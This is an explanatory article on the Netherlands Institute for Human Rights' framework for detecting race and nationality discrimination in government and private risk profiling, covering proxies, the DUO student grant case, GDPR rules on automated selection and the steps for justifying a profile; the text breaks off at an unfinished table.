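# The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' test for discrimination in government risk profiling

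## What the framework is for and which profiles it covers

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) is the country's national human rights body and equality supervisor. In 2021 it published an assessment framework (*toetsingskader*), a test for deciding when a government risk profile discriminates by race or nationality, and in January 2025 it replaced that test with a stricter version. A risk profile consists of one or more general criteria that an agency uses to choose whom to check when it has no concrete information about an offence or an offender. Tax inspectors, municipal welfare offices, the police and the border force all use such profiles. The test examines whether a profile makes a distinction by race or nationality and, if so, whether the agency can justify it.

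### Why agencies profile

Agencies often lack the staff to check everyone, so they can either draw names at random or concentrate on the groups in which they expect to find the most violations. The 2025 version of the framework, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), lists three usual sources for that expectation. The first is statistics on past violations. For example, the Tax Administration checks home-ownership deductions more often in the year someone buys a house because, according to its own figures, first claims contain errors far more often than average. The second is reasoning, as when a welfare office supposes that claimants over 55 are more likely than young ones to own inherited assets. The third is experience, which may be an officer's trained ability to spot "suspicious behaviour" or an organisation's knowledge of where people broke the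 rules before.

Whatever the source of its expectation, the agency turns it into criteria, checks the people or files that match, and accepts that it will miss some offenders among the rest. Someone who matches is not a suspect, because the agency has no more evidence against that person than against someone picked at random.

Records of past violations have a weakness because they depend on where inspectors looked. Suppose two groups have 10,000 members each, and 5 percent of each group breaks a rule. An agency checks 2,000 people from group A and 500 from group B, picking at random within each group. It finds about 100 offenders in A and 25 in B, so 80 percent of the offenders in its files belong to A. If it uses that share to divide the next year's 2,500 checks, it sends 2,000 to A again, and the pattern repeats each year. If a manager takes the four-to-one count as a reason to check A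 even more, the gap grows. The hit rate would reveal the error, since it is 5 percent for both groups, but only if the agency also records the checks that found nothing.

The Institute called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in the 2021 version, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Discriminatie door risicoprofielen* (2021), and urged extreme caution with crime statistics. Jan-Peter Loof, then its vice-chair, gave senators the same warning in February 2022. According to the transcript, Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar gesprek* (2022), he also suggested that the law declare evidence from a discriminatory check irrelevant, which he said would make agencies very careful with such methods.

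### What the Institute can and cannot do

The Institute opened in 2012 as the successor to the Equal Treatment Commission. It does research, advises government and parliament, trains officials and rules on individual complaints of discrimination. In 2021 it received 739 requests for a ruling and issued 156 rulings (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, *Jaarverslag 2021*, 2022).

A ruling is a legal opinion and carries no sanction, so an agency that disagrees with it can keep using its profile. Still, 88 percent of the organisations that the Institute ruled against in 2021 took measures afterwards. That figure is a less reliable guide to how agencies would respond to rulings on risk profiles, because about half of that year's rulings concerned the labour market, and an employer who changes a recruitment procedure gives up less than a tax service that has to rebuild its selection system.

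The Institute has stronger powers when it investigates. It can open an inquiry on its own initiative and demand data, as it did with the Tax Administration's benefits office. However, the law lets a body withhold some information, for instance for national security reasons.

The General Equal Treatment Act (AWGB, here the Equal Treatment Act) sets a tighter limit, because it determines which matters the Institute may rule on. The 1994 Act covers work and the supply of goods and services, so it applies to a public body that acts as an employer, a landlord or a service provider. It does not cover most of what government does to citizens on its own authority (which lawyers call unilateral government action), including policing, granting permits and collecting tax. The one exception, in place since 2004 to comply with an EU directive, is that the Act also forbids distinction by race in social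 protection, which includes social security, student finance and housing benefit. The Institute can therefore rule on a parent's complaint that the benefits office singled her out for her ethnic origin, but not on a complaint that concerns only her nationality, or on a complaint that the police stopped her in the street because of her skin colour.

Lawmakers left this gap on purpose. In 1993 the MP Groenman proposed to bring all government action under the Act. The interior minister, Dales, answered that Article 1 of the Constitution already forbade discrimination by the state, and Groenman withdrew the amendment. In 2008 the cabinet added a second objection, that unilateral government action requires officials to weigh the general interest, and the Act leaves no room for that. In May 2022 the legal sociologist Kees Groenendijk and Arriën Kruyt, a former deputy member of the Equal Treatment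 Commission, attacked both arguments in *ALGEMENE WET GELIJKE BEHANDELING ook van toepassing op handelen van de overheid*. They point out that neither the Constitution nor the human rights treaties make an exception for the general interest. By their count, more than 85 of the 500 cases the Institute closed in 2020 were complaints it had to dismiss without investigation because they concerned government action.

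Those complainants could in principle go to an administrative court, but Loof told the senators that this route works badly for risk profiles because the judge sees a single decision about one person. The letter announcing the decision does not mention how the agency selected that person, so neither the citizen nor the judge can see a pattern. In September 2025 the interior minister told parliament that the ministry was still working out what an extension of the Act to unilateral government action should look like (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

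The Constitution and treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights prohibit discrimination by the police and tax inspectors. Because the Institute based the framework on these wider norms, it can set out what the law requires of a police profile even though it may not rule on a complaint about one.

### Distinction, race and nationality

Dutch lawyers separate "distinction" (*onderscheid*) from "discrimination". A distinction is a difference in treatment between people in comparable situations, and it becomes discrimination only if it has no objective justification. In the 2025 version, the Institute reasons that every risk profile makes a distinction of some kind, because the agency checks some people and not others when nobody in the population is under suspicion yet. Where race or nationality is involved, a higher chance of being checked already counts as a disadvantage, even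 if the person never notices the check and no penalty follows.

A direct distinction exists when race or nationality is one of the criteria, for example when a police officer stops a man because he has dark skin. An indirect distinction arises when a criterion looks neutral but disproportionately affects people of a certain race or nationality, as a postcode can when it acts as a proxy for origin. The 2021 version gives the example of an agency that concentrates on a postcode or neighbourhood where certain population groups are overrepresented.

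In discrimination law, "race" covers skin colour, descent, and ethnic or national origin. The term implies no belief in biological races and is much broader than the word in everyday Dutch. "Nationality" means citizenship, the legal bond between a person and a state. A woman with only a Dutch passport whose parents grew up in Turkey has Dutch nationality and Turkish national origin. A profile that selects people with foreign passports will not select her, but one that uses her parents' country of birth may, which raises a question of race. The difference matters because a state may sometimes treat citizens and non-citizens differently, for instance when it decides who may enter the country.

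### The benefits scandal and the two versions

The framework came out of the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), in which the Tax Administration's benefits office pursued parents far too harshly for supposed fraud. Groenendijk and Kruyt describe how the Tax Administration investigated Dutch citizens from immigrant groups more strictly because of a second nationality, a surname, their religion or gifts to a mosque. It put others on a blacklist of fraudsters without first establishing that they had committed fraud. People on the list could not get debt restructuring, and welfare offices also saw them as fraudsters. The Dutch data protection authority established that the benefits office had wrongly recorded applicants' nationality. A statistical analysis published by the Institute in September 2022 confirmed that a disproportionate number of the people affected had a migration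 background.

By then the first version of the framework was already in use. The Institute had started a project on institutional racism in January 2021 and published the framework on 1 December of that year. Accounts differ slightly on who initiated it. In its annual report, the Institute describes the framework as part of its own project, worked out in coordination with the Interior Ministry. Ministry civil servants later wrote in an advice to their minister, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beslisnota reactie toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), that the ministry had commissioned it. The minister at the time took the framework as the starting point for the cabinet's position on ethnic profiling.

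On 28 January 2025 the Institute issued the replacement, citing new case law, new research and policy insights, and conversations with enforcement agencies and civil society groups. The best-known change is that an agency checking for violations may now never use race as a direct criterion. The Institute also wrote a much fuller chapter on the duty of precaution, an agency's obligation to look for and prevent discrimination that it knows of or should have known of. The 2025 text has a full version with the legal reasoning and a short one for people who build, use or supervise risk models.

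Neither version is a law. In 2021 the Institute described its text as the legal minimum, drawn from the rulings of national and international courts, and added that government was free to adopt stricter rules. Ignoring the framework is therefore not itself illegal, but an agency that does so risks breaking the Constitution, the treaties or the Equal Treatment Act. The size of that risk depends on whether the Institute has interpreted the rulings correctly.

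### Which profiles fall under it

The framework covers risk profiles regardless of the technique used. A risk profile can be an algorithm that ranks benefit files, a paper manual with a single criterion, a team leader's spoken instruction, or an officer's choice of whom to stop on the street. The criteria may concern a person, a file, someone's behaviour or their location. Since 2025 the framework has also expressly covered higher-level policy decisions, such as sending extra inspectors to one neighbourhood. These forms often occur together. When an algorithm picks files and an official then decides which of them to pursue, the Institute wants each selection tested separately, since bias can enter at either point.

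The 2021 version addressed only government officials. In 2025 the Institute expressly included private firms that check whether people follow rules, such as insurers looking for false claims and banks enforcing anti-money-laundering policy. It had reason to do so, having recently found that two banks made a forbidden distinction by race when screening transactions under sanctions law.

The framework does not cover descriptions of a known suspect. If witnesses saw a tall man with red hair run from a burgled shop, the police may search for a tall man with red hair, because the information is concrete and loses its use once they have caught him. The Institute also leaves out some cases that fall between suspect descriptions and risk profiles. In its example, a mayor, a prosecutor and a police chief receive intelligence about imminent violence between youth groups of particular ethnic origins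 and tell officers to watch those groups for a while. The ban on discrimination also applies to such cases, but this test was not designed for them.

The framework largely leaves out privacy, apart from a few remarks in the 2025 version on data protection law and fully automated profiling. It also largely leaves out the other grounds of discrimination, such as sex, age and disability, although religion can matter where it points to someone's ethnicity. A profile can therefore pass the whole test and still be unlawful, for example because the agency had no right to hold the data.

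### Jacobine Geel

Jacobine Geel, a television presenter who also held several supervisory posts, became chair of the Institute on 1 September 2021, three months before the framework appeared. The Institute wrote the framework in a project that had begun that January.

She gave her fullest public statement on discrimination by government on 14 February 2022, when she and Loof appeared before the Senate's inquiry committee on the effectiveness of anti-discrimination law. She began with the gap between law and practice, and described practice as tough, stubborn and many-sided. In her experience, malice causes the smallest share of cases, while unawareness, ignorance and sometimes indifference cause far more.

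Geel told the senators that equal treatment law hardly applies to government action, and that supervisors should look at how a scheme works in practice as well as at its design. Her example was the benefits scandal, where the scheme turned out very badly for large groups of people, although it is often hard to show on paper that such a scheme was wrong from the start. Overseeing how it operated might have exposed the fault sooner than waiting for victims to come forward. She also argued for considering similar complaints together, because fifty of them show that something is going on even if one alone may prove nothing. That reasoning suits risk profiles well, because an indirect distinction is visible only in the totals. Geel did not mention risk profiles in the hearing, but Loof raised biased selection.

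When asked whether she was describing mere clumsiness, Geel gave the police as an example. She said officers rarely discriminate on purpose, but something in the culture and mechanisms of the work makes it "not entirely innocent". She did not ask for binding rulings, which she thought would turn a conversation about harmful patterns into a legal fight.

In her foreword to the annual report for 2021, she wrote that the benefits scandal had shown how deeply rooted prejudice is in Dutch society, and that government and citizens must learn to recognise it in behaviour and policy. She also recalled presenting the Institute's human rights award to Mpanzu Bamenga on 10 December 2021 for his fight against ethnic profiling.

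It is unclear whether Geel still holds the post. An interim chair signed the covering letter to an evaluation the Institute sent the government in October 2023, and the minister's letter of September 2025 mentions that interim chair without naming Geel or a successor. The foreword to the 2025 version is unsigned, so its call for extreme restraint in risk profiling is the Institute's rather than Geel's own.

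## Checking whether a profile selects on ethnicity or nationality

The first half of the test starts from the full list of selection criteria and a description of how the agency uses them. In the short 2025 version, the Institute turns this half into three questions: whether the profile makes a distinction at all, whether any criteria refer explicitly to race or nationality, and, if none do, whether any neutral criteria disproportionately affect people of a certain race or nationality.

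Every risk profile singles some people out for checks, so the answer to the first question is always yes. An agency cannot avoid that answer by arguing that two people's circumstances differ in some detail or that the check was brief. The Institute explained in the 2021 version that situations need only be comparable in the relevant respects and that unequal treatment needs no minimum severity, although severity counts later, when the agency tries to justify the profile. In the 2025 version, it added that selective checks can also harm the group as a whole, because they produce skewed records that can stigmatise everyone of the same origin.

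### Direct criteria and proxies

Reading the criteria in a written manual or programmed algorithm is usually enough to answer the second question. Race criteria include ethnicity, migration background, skin colour, facial features or hair that people associate with race, a named origin such as Moroccan or Somali, a non-Western-sounding name, and membership of the Roma or Dutch Traveller communities. Nationality criteria include dual nationality, a non-Dutch nationality, and possession of a Dutch or foreign passport. The agency must delete a race criterion at once, because nothing can justify it. It may keep a nationality criterion only if citizenship itself is relevant to the rule the agency enforces, and the profile must still pass the second half of the test.

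The third question takes more knowledge of society, because nothing in the wording of a proxy refers to origin. The Institute lists these in the 2025 version:

| Proxy | Why it points to race or nationality |
|---|---|
| Language or language skills | Weak Dutch often goes with recent migration |
| Postcode or neighbourhood | Population groups live unevenly spread across the country |
| Low income, or receipt of a benefit | Both are more common among people with a migration background |
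| Vocational education (mbo) | Its students relatively often have a migration background |
| Household composition | Families with a migration background are larger on average |
| Specific names, or letter patterns in names | Some occur mainly in particular ethnic minorities |
| Birthplace outside the Netherlands | People born abroad often have a migration background |
| Religion, or a gift to a mosque | Islam in the Netherlands correlates with a migration background |
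| Recently issued citizen service number | An adult with a new number has probably just arrived |
| Foreign number plate | The country of issue correlates with the driver's nationality |

Several of these come from real cases. The consultancy PwC found lists at the Tax Administration with a criterion that combined high care costs with surnames ending in "ic", which would single out people with roots in south-eastern Europe. The Supreme Court considered number plates in a 2018 case about vehicle checks.

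No list of proxies can be complete. In the 2021 version the Institute also named low literacy, which Rotterdam's audit office had warned about, and child benefit for a child who lives abroad, since most parents in that position are of non-Dutch origin. If people with a migration background catch up in income or schooling, those criteria become weaker proxies, so an agency has to repeat the check. A match with the list therefore creates a strong presumption of indirect distinction, and confirming it may take further research. A profile that combines language, religion and birthplace may describe an ethnic group so closely that it makes a direct distinction rather than an indirect one.

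Nationality can be a proxy for ethnicity, for example when an agency searches for Dutch citizens with a second passport to find those with a migration background. The European Court of Human Rights recognised this connection in *Biao v. Denmark* (2016). Denmark had made family reunification easier for people who had been citizens for at least 28 years. Most people born Danish are ethnically Danish and most who acquire citizenship later are not, so the court found that the rule indirectly discriminated by ethnic origin, even though it mentioned only citizenship.

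The short version omits vocational education from its list of proxies, so an official who uses only that document could miss one of the central criteria in the best-documented Dutch case, the student grant checks described below.

### Birthplace and names

Birthplace is harder to classify, and the Institute changed its position between the two versions. In 2021 it treated selection on a foreign birthplace as a distinction by race and cited a case from Haarlem. In 2004, while looking for patterns of fraud, Haarlem decided to re-examine welfare recipients of Somali origin. It used birthplaces from the population register and investigated all 84 recipients born in Somalia. The Equal Treatment Commission and the Haarlem court both found a direct distinction by descent that nothing could justify, because origin was the only ground for selection.

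The 2025 version lists birthplace as a proxy. The Institute bases this on *Jyske Finans*, a 2017 ruling of the EU Court of Justice about a Danish lender that asked a borrower born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity. In law, ethnicity usually rests on several shared features, such as language, religion, history and customs, so using a single feature like country of birth is normally not enough to make a direct distinction. The Institute makes an exception where an agency deliberately uses such a feature to pick out an ethnic group. Haarlem would probably still lose under that exception, because the municipality set out to investigate Somalis and used birthplace only to find them.

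The Institute gives people more protection against indirect distinction than the EU court requires. In *Jyske Finans*, the court held that a criterion like birthplace makes an indirect distinction only if it clearly affects a particular ethnic group. "Born outside the Netherlands" covers Surinamese, Poles, Syrians and Americans, so an agency could argue that it disadvantages no particular group. The Institute does not require an effect on a particular group, so a profile that uses this criterion needs a justification.

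Even so, the 2025 version is milder on this point than the 2021 version. The 2021 decision tree gives the use of birthplace to detect social security fraud as an example of direct distinction, for which the Equal Treatment Act allows no justification. Under the 2025 version, an agency that uses birthplace as one criterion among several can at least try to justify doing so. Much then depends on proof of intent, which citizens rarely have.

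Names present a similar problem, because they appear in both of the 2025 lists. A "non-Western-sounding name" is a direct criterion, in line with the Institute's own rulings, whereas "specific names" and letter patterns are proxies. A possible explanation is that an official who judges whether a name sounds foreign is judging origin, while a programmer can write a rule about surnames ending in certain letters without mentioning origin. The Institute does not spell this out, even though an agency must delete a direct criterion but may defend a proxy. An agency that compiled a list of typically Turkish surnames would find it hard to argue that it was selecting on anything other than origin.

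### Measuring disproportion

To test for an indirect distinction, the Institute compares a group's chance of being checked under the profile with the chance everyone would have if the agency picked the same number of people at random. If the group's chance is higher because of a characteristic that falls under race or nationality, the profile makes an indirect distinction.

Suppose 10,000 people receive a grant, 2,000 of them have a migration background, and the agency checks 500 recipients. If it chose them at random, everyone would have a 5 percent chance of being checked. If it uses a profile and 200 of the 500 selected have a migration background, that group's chance is 10 percent, twice the average. The overrepresentation test in the 2021 version gives the same answer, because the group makes up 40 percent of those checked and 20 percent of all recipients. Comparing the group with the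 other 8,000 recipients gives a larger number. Of those 8,000, 300 are checked, or 3.75 percent, so people with a migration background are about 2.7 times as likely to be checked. Published figures often use this second comparison, which is not equivalent to the first.

The reference group consists of the people who could have broken the rule in question. In a fraud check on one branch of small business, it is the owners in that branch. If owners with a migration background make up half of the branch and receive half of the checks, the selection is proportionate, even if people with a migration background make up only a quarter of the national population. If they instead make up 10 percent of the branch and receive 25 percent of the checks, their chance of being checked is 2.5 times the average, but a comparison with the national population would hide this.

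The Institute sets no minimum size for the gap, but it requires reliable statistical methods, and small samples can mislead. If a fifth of the reference group has a migration background and an agency draws ten people at random, there is about a one in eight chance that four or more of them will have a migration background. In the example with 500 checks, chance could not plausibly explain 200 people with a migration background when 100 were expected.

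### What an agency must look for itself

In a discrimination case, the citizen must first produce facts that make a distinction plausible. If the judge then presumes a distinction, the agency must disprove or justify it. Because citizens rarely have the data to produce such facts, the Institute argues in the 2025 version that an agency may not wait for a complaint before examining its own profile. This is the core of the duty of precaution, and breaching that duty can itself violate the ban on discrimination.

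Before using a profile, the agency must screen its criteria for well-known or reasonably likely correlations with race or nationality. Once the profile is in use, the agency must regularly discuss signs of unequal effects, record them and act on them. The Institute wants staff to record such signs before anyone discusses whether they have an innocent explanation, because a plausible explanation can easily become a reason not to record them. The agency also needs an accessible complaints procedure for people outside it. Under the short version, which goes further, agencies should stop profiling as soon as complaints or other signs suggest that people of a certain ethnic background are selected more often, and find out why.

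The last part of the duty is to analyse outcomes statistically, but the Institute is less clear about when an agency has to do this. In its summary of the steps, it calls for periodic statistical checks. In its fuller explanation, it says that an analysis may be useful and necessary when there are serious signs and the known correlations give no clear answer. Only periodic checks would catch a proxy that nobody has thought of.

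Agencies have a duty to detect unequal effects, but measuring them requires information about ethnicity, which data protection law treats as a special category of personal data. An agency needs a valid legal ground to process this information, and lawyers disagree about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides one for this purpose. The EU's AI Act allows research into discriminatory AI systems, but it does not cover the many risk profiles that are simple rules or paper instructions. The Institute thinks parliament may have to legislate for the remaining cases, and advises agencies in doubt to consult the data protection authority.

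### Choices on the street

When a police officer or an airport guard picks someone out, there may be no written criterion to examine. Skin colour can influence the choice without the officer noticing, and the officer may sincerely give "suspicious behaviour" as the reason. The Institute therefore requires organisations that rely on such choices to train staff to select without prejudice, tell them explicitly that race and ethnicity are not criteria for a check, and act against racist views in their own ranks. They must also collect data on selection decisions and be able to explain each stop. These last two duties follow partly from European case law, which requires that a person with an arguable claim of racist selection can have it tested objectively.

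A state that neglects these duties may have to prove that it did not discriminate, as happened in *Wa Baile v. Switzerland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2024. Mr Wa Baile said Swiss police had checked his identity because of his skin colour. The officers denied this and said he had behaved suspiciously. A claimant would normally struggle to prove discrimination with only these two accounts. But several reports had described ethnic profiling as a structural problem in the Swiss police, and the police lacked adequate training and procedures to prevent it. Partly because of this, the court shifted the burden of proof to Switzerland. Switzerland could not show that skin colour had played no role, and the court found discrimination.

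Whether training works is less certain. In a 2024 literature review, the WODC, the justice ministry's research centre, found few demonstrably effective methods against ethnic profiling by the police and called for more Dutch research. The Institute says organisations remain responsible for developing better methods if the existing ones fail. A training course may therefore help an agency in court without changing whom its officers stop, which makes the records of those stops more important.

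### The student grant checks

The student finance agency DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs) pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023 it used a risk profile to find students who claimed the grant while still living at home. The profile had three criteria: type of education, age, and the distance between the student's registered address and their parents' address. Each category within a criterion had a fixed weight, and the weights added up to a score between 0 and 180 for each student. Staff then went down regional lists in order of score and decided who would get a home visit, with the help of work instructions.

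In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students whom lawyers had assisted against DUO's accusations had a migration background. Because the count covered only students who had found a lawyer, it could not show whether the profile selected on ethnicity or nationality. DUO then commissioned Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Its first report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), found no criterion in the profile that referred directly to ethnicity or nationality. The researchers did not yet have data on the students' origin, so they tested whether the profile's criteria were linked to misuse, using random samples of 387 students from 2014 and 293 from 2017. Age had no statistically significant link with misuse, and education type had one only in the 2014 sample. Distance had a consistent link, though mainly in certain bands, such as under 1 kilometre.

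In 2014, 38.9 percent of the checks selected by the whole procedure uncovered misuse, against 3.6 percent in that year's random sample. This difference matters for the justification, but it doesn't show who was checked. The researchers also noticed that staff gave extra weight to distance, which the score had already counted. Students registered within 1 kilometre of their parents had scores three times the average, but their chance of a home visit was 6.8 times the average.

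In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied the missing data on origin, covering more than 300,000 grant recipients over several years. It released totals only for groups of more than ten people, so the researchers could measure the disparity without learning any individual's background. The results appeared in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). The main figures come from 2014, when university and vocational students could both receive the grant, and they compare students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin:

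| Step in 2014 | Students with a non-European migration background, relative to those of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| High-risk label from the profile | 2.0 times as often |
| Manual selection for a home visit | 6.2 times as often |
| Home visit that revealed no misuse | 3.0 times as likely |

The reference group, everyone who received the grant, was the right one. The figures also support the Institute's demand for a separate test of each selection, because most of the disparity arose after the algorithm had finished. Among students with the same high-risk label, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen by hand. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and pointed to the work instructions as a possible cause, for example because they excluded student houses from visits and drew attention to students who lived with relatives.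 The study did not establish how much each instruction contributed, or whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, since the random samples were too small for that.

The main proxies in the profile were the lowest levels of vocational education and a short distance to the parents' home. The Institute's 2025 list includes vocational education but not distance, so an official who used it to screen the same profile today would catch only part of the problem. Distance to a parent's home has no obvious connection with ethnicity, and the link was found only through outcome data. This is a strong argument for periodic statistical checks, even when no one has complained.

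DUO first claimed that it had never received warnings of ethnic profiling, but two lawyers and a student had reported suspicions of it, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*. Algorithm Audit had found no evidence of outside warnings, but it worked from documents that DUO supplied and could not tell whether it had them all. In 2019, after the childcare benefits scandal, DUO examined whether its model discriminated directly, which is the Institute's second question, and concluded that it did not. It apparently never examined indirect discrimination, which is the third.

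The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, suspended the algorithm in 2023, and DUO switched to random home visits. After an investigation by PwC, the ministry admitted that it and DUO had failed to address earlier signs of possible prejudice (Times Higher Education, *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*). Dijkgraaf concluded that the checks had discriminated indirectly and apologised on behalf of the cabinet. He repeated the apology in the lower house (Tweede Kamer) on 21 March 2024. In the same debate, the MPs Mpanzu Bamenga and Stultiens argued in *Motie van de leden Bamenga en Stultiens* (2024) that agencies should be allowed to use fraud-detection algorithms only if they test them regularly. Bamenga had received the Institute's award in 2021.

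Later in 2024, the next cabinet announced it intended to reverse DUO's decisions and compensate the students so they would not each have to go to court. The minister acknowledged that this would also compensate some students who had deliberately misused the grant.

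## Judging whether the selection can be justified

An agency whose profile distinguishes by race or nationality must either justify the distinction or stop using the profile. In the 2025 version, the Institute begins this half of the test with a preliminary question that rules out profiles that use race as a criterion and profiles that run without human intervention. The first exclusion comes from discrimination law and the second from data protection law, where the rule has more exceptions than the Institute's wording suggests. All other profiles go through four steps, which concern their aim, suitability, necessity and proportionality.

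### Race as a criterion

The legal basis for this ban depends on who runs the profile. Welfare offices, banks and insurers fall under the Equal Treatment Act, which has no exception allowing them to use race in a risk profile. For the police, the border force and tax inspectors, the Institute relies on the European Court of Human Rights, which has held that a state can never justify a difference in treatment based solely or decisively on race.

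The Institute holds that, without concrete information about an offence, a race criterion can express only the general claim that people of a certain origin break the rule more often. It considers that claim decisive whatever other criteria the profile contains, so an agency cannot defend its profile by replying that origin is only one of five criteria. The decision tree in the 2021 version, *Leidt een risicoprofiel tot discriminatie op grond van ras of nationaliteit?*, still allowed race as one criterion among several if there were very weighty reasons. Even if a criterion with a small weight changes few selections, origin makes the difference for each person it adds to the list.

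Under the Institute's test, statistics cannot justify a criterion based on ethnic origin. The Institute considers it unjust to extend the misconduct of some people to everyone of the same origin. It adds that crime figures may reflect earlier selective checks, and that differences between ethnic groups often shrink considerably once researchers correct for income and other social factors. Better data could overcome these last two objections, so the ban depends on the argument about justice.

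### Fully automated profiling

In the short version, the Institute tells officials that fully automated risk profiling is "always" prohibited. It includes this rule because a machine-learning system might set its own criteria and so distinguish by race without anyone choosing to. The legal basis is Article 22 of the GDPR, which is narrower than this rule and has exceptions.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similarly significant degree. It therefore restricts how a profile may be used, but not profiling itself. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law permits the decision and contains suitable safeguards. The Netherlands has used this third exception to let public bodies automate simple decisions,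 such as granting child benefit, but Dutch law excludes decisions based on profiling from this general permission. An agency therefore needs a specific statute to automate decisions based solely on a risk profile. Without such a statute, the Institute's conclusion is correct for Dutch government bodies, but "always" is too strong because parliament could pass one.

It is harder to say when a computer has taken a decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. The bank decides whether to lend, but the court treated the score itself as an automated decision where the bank almost always follows it. Dutch agencies then had to ask whether a computer that flags a tax return has already decided something about the taxpayer. In March 2024 the state's lawyer advised the finance ministry that it probably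 has.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) took a more permissive view that October in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). Flagging a return does not change anyone's legal position, so the question is whether it significantly affects the person in some other way. A request for more information or a routine check normally has no significant effect, but an unannounced home visit does if it follows from the computer's selection alone. The effect may also be significant if the flag leads to checks year after year or if the agency passes it on to other authorities.

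According to the authority, an agency may select people automatically without a specific statute if it meets five conditions:

- It has examined the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
- It periodically examines whether the selection discriminates after all.
- The selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention.
- The selection has no other significant effects automatically, for example because the system stores or shares the risk label.
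- The person can find out about the selection, at the latest when the agency announces its decision.

Human intervention is meaningful only if the official knows how the selection rule works and can judge whether it was right to select this person. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, interviewed staff at eleven public agencies and found that some officials cannot see why the system selected a file. Agencies sometimes withhold the reason on purpose, so that the official assesses the file without prejudice. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the authority's condition.

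Legal scholars disagree with the authority on several points, which Drouen and colleagues summarise. Çapkurt argues that the authority looks at what the official knows about the system, while the EU court looks at how strongly the system's output influences what the official does. The two tests can lead to different results. For example, if officials understood a profile perfectly and still sent an inspector to 98 of every 100 people it selected, they would meet the authority's knowledge requirement, but under the reasoning in *SCHUFA* the decision may well count as automated. Zwenne, Van der Voorn and Zamani also think the case law best supports treating the selection itself as a decision, which Article 22 in principle prohibits if it significantly affects the person. The authority replied to Çapkurt that it had been advising on a specific income tax case and had not meant to analyse Article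 22 alone.

The cabinet adopted the authority's advice in December 2024, so agencies now work with the five conditions. In August 2025 the authority urgently asked the Tax Administration to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools against Article 22 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025)).

Human intervention is also a weaker safeguard against discrimination than its place in the framework suggests, because most of the disparity in the student grant checks arose in the manual step.

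### Profiles that nobody can explain

Some self-learning systems adjust their own decision rules as they process new data. If an official reviews everything such a system selects, the ban on full automation does not apply, but the official may still be unable to say why the system chose one person over another. The Institute considers an objective justification impossible in that case. The later steps require the agency to show what each criterion contributes and whether the agency could do without it, which it cannot do if it does not know the criteria. The agency also may not let the system apply criteria that nobody at the agency has chosen and evaluated.

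The data protection authority reaches the same conclusion based on the right to an effective legal remedy. Someone who suspects discrimination cannot challenge a selection rule that neither they nor a judge can examine, so the authority says an agency may not use such a rule. It bases this on a 2022 ruling of the EU Court of Justice about airline passenger data. It gives the weights in a neural network as an example of criteria that are hard to test.

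For now the problem affects few agencies, since most of those in the study by Drouen and colleagues described their tools as simple decision trees and did not yet use AI for selection. Agencies that do use AI will have additional duties under the EU's AI Act. The Institute expects most risk profiles that run on AI to count as "high-risk" systems, which must meet requirements for data quality, documentation, human oversight and a prior assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. After the Institute wrote this in January 2025, an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The GDPR and the ban on discrimination apply in the meantime.

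### When nationality may count

States created nationality to treat citizens and non-citizens differently, so the European Court of Human Rights regards it as a less suspect ground than race. The Institute therefore allows an agency to use nationality, but only if citizenship itself is relevant to the offence. One example is a check on compliance with international sanctions against a country. Another is a tax offence that only people with more than one nationality or passport can commit, or that they mainly commit. The Institute expects such cases to be rare.

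A correlation between a selection criterion and errors is not enough to justify using the criterion. Suppose an agency's figures show that citizens of a certain country make mistakes on a benefit form twice as often as Dutch citizens. Checking them more often would uncover more errors, but their nationality does not cause those errors. The cause might be the language of the form or unfamiliarity with the Dutch system, and both also affect some Dutch citizens. The agency is therefore not allowed to select people by nationality, however accurate its figures are.

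A nationality criterion must pass the four steps even if it is relevant. A private company also needs a basis in legislation to use one. Sanctions law does not excuse a company that selects on origin instead of citizenship, as the Institute's rulings against the two banks show.

### The four steps

The first step requires a legitimate aim, and most profiles pass it. The agency records which rules it wants to enforce, and checks that it has the legal power to enforce them and that the aim is not discriminatory. Enforcing the law is a legitimate aim, and so is a company's aim of catching customers who cheat.

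The second step, suitability, requires measurement. According to the short version, the agency first checks people at random to see how many violations it finds. It then tries out the profile without imposing sanctions and compares the results. Checks based on the profile must find substantially more violations than random checks do. The agency also has to measure each criterion separately, because a profile can perform well even if one of its criteria is useless. This happened at DUO, where distance predicted misuse and age did not. If a criterion that causes the distinction adds nothing, the agency must delete it. If the profile passes, the agency must keep measuring, since a criterion can become less useful over time.

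Such a trial has a cost of its own, because the people in it still undergo a check.

The third step is necessity. The agency must show that it has no reasonable alternative that makes less of a distinction or none at all. An alternative is reasonable if it helps to achieve the aim, is affordable and practicable, and has no other unacceptable drawbacks. In the full version, the Institute adds that an alternative remains reasonable if it costs marginally more or finds slightly fewer violations. Under the short version, a profile passes this step and reaches the fourth if either its effectiveness or its practical advantages are great enough.

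The last step weighs what the profile achieves against the harm it does. The Institute lists six factors:

| Factor | How it affects the balance |
|---|---|
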